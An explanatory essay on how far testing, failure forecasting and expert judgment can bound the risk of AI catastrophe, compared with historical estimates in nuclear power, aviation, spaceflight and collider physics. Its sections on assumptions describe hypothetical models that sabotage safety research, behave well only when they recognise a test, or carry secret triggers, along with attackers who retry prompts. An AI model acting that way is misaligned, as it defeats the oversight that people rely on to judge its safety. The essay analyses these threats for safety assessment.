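A good record of use can establish how often driverless cars are involved in injury crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Injury crashes are common enough for analysts to count them, compare the two rates and say how uncertain the comparison is.

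Even this record provides much weaker evidence about more severe harms. American roads have seen a little more than one death per 100 million miles in recent years, so average traffic would produce only about three deaths over the distance Waymo studied. If a fleet drove 270 million miles with no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is hardly better than the human average. The record would provide almost no evidence about the rate of crashes that kill 50 people.

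The risk of an AI catastrophe is even harder to bound through testing than the risk of a car crash, because AI use has no natural unit like the mile. Miles of city driving are much alike, and a dangerous fault in the car would have millions of chances to show up. But a model might help someone build a weapon only once, after years of harmless use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models are easier to test than autopilots in one respect, because testers can measure how close a model came to failing. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous question 9,999 times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when the researchers sampled 10,000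 answers to each question, they got at least one harmful answer for 74% of the questions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened. Their method has five steps:

1. They collect a sample of prompts, say 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt they measure the probability p that the response shows the unwanted behavior. They either sample many responses or read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.
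3. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. They take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a sample of 1,000, about 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches the top score and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of this rarity will lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the score.
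5. They fit the line and extend it to a greater rarity, such as 1 in 100,000. Converting the score at that point back into a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous prompt among 100,000.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of succeeding, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. On a straight line of this kind, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor, here three, so the probabilities run 10^−6, 10^−2, 10^−0.67, 10^−0.22. The worst prompt in 10,000 should succeed about 22% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 60% of the time. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

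Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In the more favorable case of forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, the new method came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

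These are good results for a difficult task, and a developer could use them to find and fix a weakness before release. They are less useful for stating a bound. The forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements needed. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test samples, because they needed to check the answers. They expect longer forecasts to require only a little more extrapolation on the graph, but going from 1,000 prompts to ten billion means extending the line by seven orders of magnitude from only ten points, with no test results to check the forecast against.

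In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that the dataset's compilers had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models.

The most likely way for such a forecast to go badly wrong is that people send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. If the ordinary prompts have nothing in common with the rare ones, the highest test scores describe only the ordinary ones, and a line fitted to those scores gives the wrong forecast. A better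 method of fitting the line wouldn't fix this, because the sample contains no information about the rare prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it to make the forecasts more accurate. In two artificial settings (a game in which the model must keep a password secret and a simulated maze with traps), this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With a constraint against this, training made the model safer and easier to forecast. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The training also needs many examples of the rare dangerous prompts, so it offers little protection against kinds of prompt nobody has thought of.

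### Searching for failures and looking inside the model

Testers can also make failures more common on purpose and then correct for it, a method called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while producing a response) to make it more likely to cause harm. They collect harmful responses from the altered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain response, that response gets a weight of 1/1,000. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would cause harm.

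The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500. However, the researchers could check it only against 10,000 ordinary responses per question. They report some estimates far below one in a billion, which nobody could confirm by ordinary sampling. The method also depends on another AI model to judge which responses are harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models (2026)* pursues the same goal with a random walk through possible responses, though Angell and colleagues note that its experiments concern the readability of short stories.

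Both methods need to find examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether one could estimate the probability of a failure without ever seeing it. They fed random text to very small models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular word or word fragment as the next one. They ran each model more than 4 billion times to find words and fragments that it chose with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each method they tested only about 65,000 runs to estimate these probabilities.

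Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind uses the list of numbers the model computes just before it chooses a word. They record this list for each run and split it into two uncorrelated parts. They then assume that the parts are fully independent, which lets them combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. From 65,000 real runs they get 65,000 × 65,000, or about 4 billion, artificial ones, and they count how many of these would produce the target.

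Importance sampling did better than this in their tests, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more excited about looking inside the model, because some failures may be practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. No search would find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone who understands the function can say how probable that output is. A model with a secret trigger for bad behavior might be similar.

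Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated these experiments and found that the earlier methods err in opposite directions. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method never gave zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had corrected their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know for a real model.

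Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event could be nine successive one-in-ten events. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the older recombination method, but they were more scattered, and some were far too low. Which method is better depends on what the estimate is for. A developer who wants to state an upper bound should prefer a method that errs on the high side, and the older method performed better when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily. Parulekar and Liu say that their method does not certify safety and that nobody has tested whether it works on models of modern size.

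### From a failure to a catastrophe

Suppose that these methods improve, and a developer can show that its model fails no more than once in a billion queries. If people send it ten billion queries a year, the expected number of failures is

10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10 a year.

At least one failure is then practically certain. To bring the annual chance of any failure below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need a failure rate below one in 100 trillion queries. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 trillion failure-free queries. At ten billion queries a year, that is 30,000 years of use, so counting queries instead of years does not make the bound easier to show.

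Most failures don't kill anyone. If a failure means that the model gives a user accurate help with a biological weapon when it should have refused, whether a catastrophe follows depends on the user. With ten failures a year, the annual risk stays below 1 in 10,000 if no more than 1 failure in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe. That would hold if, for example, 1 in 1,000 of these users intended to kill people and 1 in 100 of those succeeded.

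Those fractions also depend on the model's safeguards. Ordinary users rarely try to get past them, so the people who receive dangerous help may be mostly those who worked hard to get it. If half of them meant to use it, the annual risk would be 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10,000, with the same test results.

Some catastrophes build up over many responses. A misaligned model might sabotage safety research through thousands of small acts, each of which would pass as an honest mistake. A test that scored one response at a time could miss all of them, in which case a low failure rate per query would be true but almost irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe.

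### Where the assumptions break down

The arithmetic above assumes that the test inputs resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its surroundings, and that the same operating system could be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. For rare failures, even a close resemblance isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. In their proof, only two of the inputs in use behave differently, however many there are. Among ten billion queries, a developer would have to notice the two that were unlike anything in the tests.

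Slightly rewording a question can change the probability of a harmful answer as much as changing its subject. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that one question had a probability of about 1 in 200 billion of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model. A rewording with practically the same meaning had a probability of about 1 in 700. A developer who tested only the original question and assumed the result held for the rewording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 300 million.

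Independence is also hard to achieve. Test prompts often come from templates, and 30,000 variations on 300 ideas may provide little more evidence about unfamiliar dangers than the 300 would. The same problem affects layers of protection. If a model and a separate filter each stop 99% of dangerous requests, only 1 in 10,000 gets through, provided that the two fail independently. If half the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, 1 in 200 gets through. Experiments with flight-type software give reason to expect such shared failures. When separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

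Updates are also a problem, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again, but developers of frontier models replace them within months.

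Attackers adapt, contrary to the assumption behind statistical bounds, which describe prompts drawn at random. An attacker chooses prompts because they work. If a prompt succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker can use a program to send it 10,000 times, which gives a 63% chance of success. Attackers can also share prompts, so one that was one in a billion last week may be common this week. Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who do not adapt. Professional testers can imitate those who do, and they find many weaknesses this way, but their failure to break a model shows only that it withstood those testers for that long.

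Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as it does in use. Engineers don't have this problem with a bridge, which behaves the same whether or not someone is inspecting it. A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for human judges. Models recognized tests more easily when the transcripts showed them acting as agents, which is also where many of the gravest risks lie. Today's models are much more capable than those tested, so 83%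 may well be too low for them.

Recognizing a test doesn't affect the result if the model would have behaved well anyway. But suppose that a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, and that it recognizes nine tests in ten. Then only about 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behavior in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, the trials provide no such evidence. A model could also pass the tests without being good at recognizing them. It could behave well by default and wait for a sign that no tester could easily fake, such as months of consistent news from the outside world.

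More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model. Wu and Hilton suggested instead defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a small probability to anything the model might meet in use. An estimate based on the model's internals might then show that the model would do something catastrophic on some of those inputs, even if nobody could find or construct one. They offered this as a reason to develop better methods and did not try it.

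## How earlier numerical bounds fared in nuclear power, spaceflight and physics

Engineers and physicists have several times calculated the probability of a disaster too rare to measure by testing. Enough years have passed to compare some of their figures with what happened. Others are too small to check this way, but outsiders have found mistakes in the reasoning behind them.

### The reactor safety study

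The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. There was too little operating experience to show this. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel, which by the rule of three supports an upper bound no lower than 1.5% a year for each reactor. Earlier calculations had given wildly inconsistent answers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. When the commission considered a more ambitious attempt, one of its officials, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

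The Atomic Energy Commission went ahead, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The *Reactor Safety Study*, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, relied on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Nobody had enough data on the failure of whole safety systems, but pumps and valves break often enough to have known failure rates, so the analysts could calculate the unknown probability from known ones.

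Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and this sequence melts the core once in 10 million reactor-years. But if both pumps draw on a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the sequence melts the core about once in 900,000 reactor-years. When one fault disables both pumps, engineers call it a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooked the shared supply would underestimate the frequency of this sequence by a factor of 11, even with perfect data on the pumps.

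Rasmussen's team traced thousands of accident sequences and estimated a total of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, the chance of a melt somewhere would be 1 in 200 a year. The team expected most melts to kill nobody, and estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. They thought their probabilities could be off by about a factor of five in either direction.

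Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain the error bands were too narrow. Rasmussen's study had too little data and handled common-cause failures poorly, but it also gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the risk look larger. The reviewers also pointed out that nobody can prove that a set of event trees is complete. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

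The nuclear industry's side largely agreed that the study understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was probably too high by a factor of 12, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979, the NRC (1979) announced that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the agency's historian in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident restored the study's reputation because Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. The study had correctly identified weaknesses in reactors, even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of overall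 risk.

### Goals and the record since

The NRC later adopted numerical safety goals but did not treat them as bounds that each plant had to prove. In documents from the 1990s, it gave a subsidiary goal of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and told staff not to use the safety goals for specific licensing decisions. It later insisted that they were "goals" and not limits.

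When the NRC compares a calculated risk with a guideline, it normally uses the mean of the analysts' uncertain estimates. In one NRC example, the analysts are 90% sure that a plant's true rate of core damage lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year, and the mean is about 1 in 37,000. A plant with the same spread of uncertainty and a mean of exactly 1 in 10,000 would just meet the goal, even though there would be a 24% chance that its true rate exceeded it. If the NRC compared a 95% upper bound with the goal instead, a plant could meet the goal only if that chance were 5% or less.

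Critics of these calculations compare them with the world's accident record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event or three. If the true rate were one event per 20,000 reactor-years, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 events on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. At one per 100,000, it would be about 1 in 2,000. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of nuclear accidents, finds that almost all earlier studies of this kind concluded that the industry's method greatly underestimates the risk.

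This comparison combines very different reactor designs. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, while the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design. American reactors of the types the team studied have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year could be right, since it implies an 18% chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years. But a rate ten times higher would fit the record at least as well. Half a century later, this record alone supports a 95% upper bound of only about 1 in 840 per reactor-year, so confidence in a much lower rate still depends on the team's calculation.

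Some parts of the calculation have held up well. The NRC reports that the assumed failure rates for components broadly match operating experience. Researchers also compared the calculated and observed reliability of five types of safety system. The figures agreed reasonably well for four types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Accident sequences that analysts left out have been a bigger problem. Analysts developed detailed fire models after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. US analysts began to study reactors that were shut down or running at low power only after French researchers found that the risk in those conditions could rival the risk at full power.

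Before the Fukushima accident, risk assessments for Japanese nuclear plants covered only events that began inside the plant, according to the US National Academies. An earthquake and tsunami then caused the meltdowns. Better data on pumps and valves would not have corrected the risk estimates, because the analysts had left out the cause of the accident.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators derived their limit from the accident record. In the 1960s, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed, for convenience and without counting, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each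 to one in a billion flight-hours.

Testing can't confirm such a small figure, so manufacturers calculate it, using fault trees and the failure rates of parts that have flown in many aircraft. They must also follow design rules that don't depend on the calculation, the most important of which is that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. If a manufacturer has badly underestimated how often a pump breaks, a second pump should still save the aircraft. Once an aircraft type is in service, airlines report faults, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet.

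Even so, a wrong assumption can exempt a dangerous failure from the one-in-a-billion limit. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counteract it within seconds, so it had not classed the failure as catastrophic, and the limit did not apply.

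### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle is a rare case in which experts gave very different risk estimates and the flight record could be used to tell which were closer. The physicist Richard Feynman compared the estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of *Challenger*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

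Over 135 missions, NASA lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as management claimed, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Management's figure was therefore almost certainly wrong. The record doesn't prove that the engineers were exactly right, particularly since NASA modified the Shuttle after the first loss.

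The Shuttle had completed 24 missions without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last flight, but this record was only very weak evidence for the lower of the two risk figures. The chance of 24 safe flights is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares warnings about *Challenger* with warnings about AI, points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that risk managers routinely have to extract imprecise, contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, and have no alternative when they can't avoid a choice. The engineers' estimate was rough but useful, which supports this view. But their success in estimating a risk as large as 1 in 100 is not evidence that similar judgment could justify a bound of 1 in 100,000.

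### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Popular accounts often say the physicists put the chance at three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces the figure to a magazine interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In Buck's account, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

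If the account is accurate, Compton had a risk threshold and an estimate that only just met it. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, but Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced it. In the Los Alamos analysis, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued from well-established physics that such a chain reaction was unreasonable to expect. They gave no probability and no basis for deriving one. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

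The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but they noted that their analysis could be incomplete, since the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 showed that this caution was sensible. As *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes, designers from the same laboratory predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

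### Particle colliders

In 1999, some members of the public worried that the RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, could destroy the Earth. Physicists looked most closely at the danger from strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory, concluded that established physical laws firmly excluded such disasters. As a second argument, which depends less on theory, it cited the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

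The reviewers used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. The bounds in their revised paper ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars to obtain a main bound of 1 in 50 million. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt" but acknowledged that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to defeat the argument.

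Kent argued that these bounds were too weak to reassure anyone on their own, but did not claim that the collider was dangerous and accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone equals 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance equals 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Kent also extended British policy on radioactive waste to argue that an acceptable risk of extinction would have to be far below one in a million billion (10^−15) a year. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. That multiplication is ordinary risk analysis, although Kent's standard is extremely strict and a critic could fairly reply that it ignores the benefits of research.

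Kent also found plain errors. The CERN physicists wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The bound was 1 in 50 million for a ten-year run, and 500 million years would contain 50 million such runs, so the bound allowed for the probable destruction of the Earth within that time. The Brookhaven reviewers first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but as far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought fresh authorization based on the revised paper.

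The lunar bounds were also weaker than they looked. The reviewers had set each one at the level of risk at which the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one. At that level the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence that the risk is lower. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a 95% bound would need an expected number of three, so it would be three times as high. Kent's own paper mistakenly overstated the most cautious bound by a factor of two, and Kent corrected this in 2015 after a reader queried the numbers.

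In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a subtler flaw in the safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they obtained an upper bound on the risk of one in a trillion a year. That result was reassuring, but Ord and colleagues observe that the laboratory had already run the collider for five years on the strength of a flawed safety report.

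### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues drew a general lesson from such cases. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only its probability if the report's argument is sound. To find the overall probability, a reader also has to consider what happens if the argument is flawed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

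P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that, even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is just 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

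The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. The CERN physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Not every error changes a conclusion, but a bound of 1 in 50 million is credible only if errors that do are very rare.

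Ord and colleagues argue that an unknown flaw could raise the true risk far more than lower it when the stated probability is almost zero, because such a probability has very little room to fall. By their reasoning, even if there were a 90% chance that their own method was wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the overall probability would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure.

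The difficult quantity is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had justified a sufficiently low value for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A physicist could answer that a mistake in a safety paper doesn't make the laws of nature more dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom's work supports this answer, since they found a real flaw and still estimated a tiny risk. But the physicist would then be relying on other reasons to think the collider safe, and would need to state them.

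Physicists strengthened the safety case for the LHC by backing up one argument with others. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any tiny black holes it made should evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black holes should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers a possible failure of the one before it, which strengthens the case far more than adding decimal places to one argument's estimate. Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk. At that level, the risk of disaster if the arguments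 are sound is negligible, and the only risk worth discussing is that all the arguments fail together.

### What AI developers can borrow

A bound of 1 in 10,000 a year is much less ambitious than these, so it can hold despite a larger chance of error. Suppose an AI developer calculates a risk of 1 in 50,000, and its argument has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed. The overall risk stays below 1 in 10,000 if the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is below about 0.8%. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, that limit falls to about 0.08%.

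A physicist has good reason to think that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the safety argument failed, but an AI developer may not. An error in a calculation about strangelets does not make strangelets more likely to exist. But an argument that a model is safe might fail because the model is misaligned and behaved well only during testing. The flaw in the argument and the danger would then have the same cause, so the probability of catastrophe given a failed argument, P(X|not A), could be quite high.

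AI developers also lack much of the evidence behind the better nuclear and aviation figures. A model's parameters don't have individual failure rates, as a reactor's pumps do. Developers can measure how often a filter or an access control fails and could combine those rates in a fault tree, but they would also have to account for a single attack that defeats several defenses at once. Reactor analysts could narrow their search because a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, though they still missed important causes. No single physical event has to precede every kind of AI catastrophe. AI developers also have no natural record of comparable events to draw on, as physicists did for the colliders.

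The aviation and nuclear power industries improved by learning from accidents in machines that stayed in service for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

Other practices transfer more easily. A developer can give critics access to its full argument and pay a separate team to attack it. Kent recommended such a team in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a companion paper, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the whole planet is at stake. A developer can also rely on several arguments that would fail for different reasons, and add safeguards that work even if its estimate is wrong, as aviation does with its rule about single failures. After the Lewis review, the NRC told its staff to send out Rasmussen's study only with a copy of the committee's criticisms. An AI developer could likewise publish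 its risk estimates only with reviewers' criticisms attached.

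## What expert judgment and forecasting can support

An analyst without failure rates to combine or a natural record to consult can still ask knowledgeable people how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers have asked hundreds of AI experts, as well as forecasters with good records on other subjects, and the answers differ by a factor of more than 100.

### How researchers collect and score estimates

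An expert elicitation starts with a precisely worded event and a deadline. Working alone, each participant first estimates the probability of the event. The organizers then show everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons behind them, and participants can revise their own. In the Delphi method, participants stay anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with someone eminent. After the last round, the organizers combine the estimates into one figure.

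The choice of average can change that figure greatly. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of a disaster at 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The median, or middle estimate, is 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 1 in 45, and about 90% of it comes from the most worried expert. If that expert became certain of disaster, the mean would rise to about 1 in 5 and the median would stay the same.

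Researchers judge forecasters partly by calibration, which is how well their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a forecaster who puts a ceasefire at 17%. The number is useful because the forecaster has given the same probability to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happened.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says so can expect an average score of 0.16, while one who says 5% can expect about 0.18. Forecasters therefore score better on average by reporting the probability they believe, but this advantage shows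 up reliably only over many questions with known answers.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy.

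On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and organizations carried on as usual. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5%. If governments and organizations instead made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

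The severity scale partly explains why these numbers are so high. It would count a million deaths as catastrophic, but also a far smaller disaster such as a single severe hurricane, which can cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial cut-off at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The 24 risks also include environmental harm and unemployment, which cause damage gradually and would mostly fall outside California's single-incident definition.

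Readers also cannot combine the figures to get a total. Calculating an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 risks of 10% each would assume that the risks are independent, but many of them overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability. They warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

The confidence intervals show how far the average might move if the researchers had drawn a different sample of similar experts. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This doesn't mean that the risk itself has a 95% chance of lying in that range, since the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

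### Experts and superforecasters

AI experts know the technology but may have no skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, therefore compared experts with superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams, and the organizers rewarded them for persuading others.

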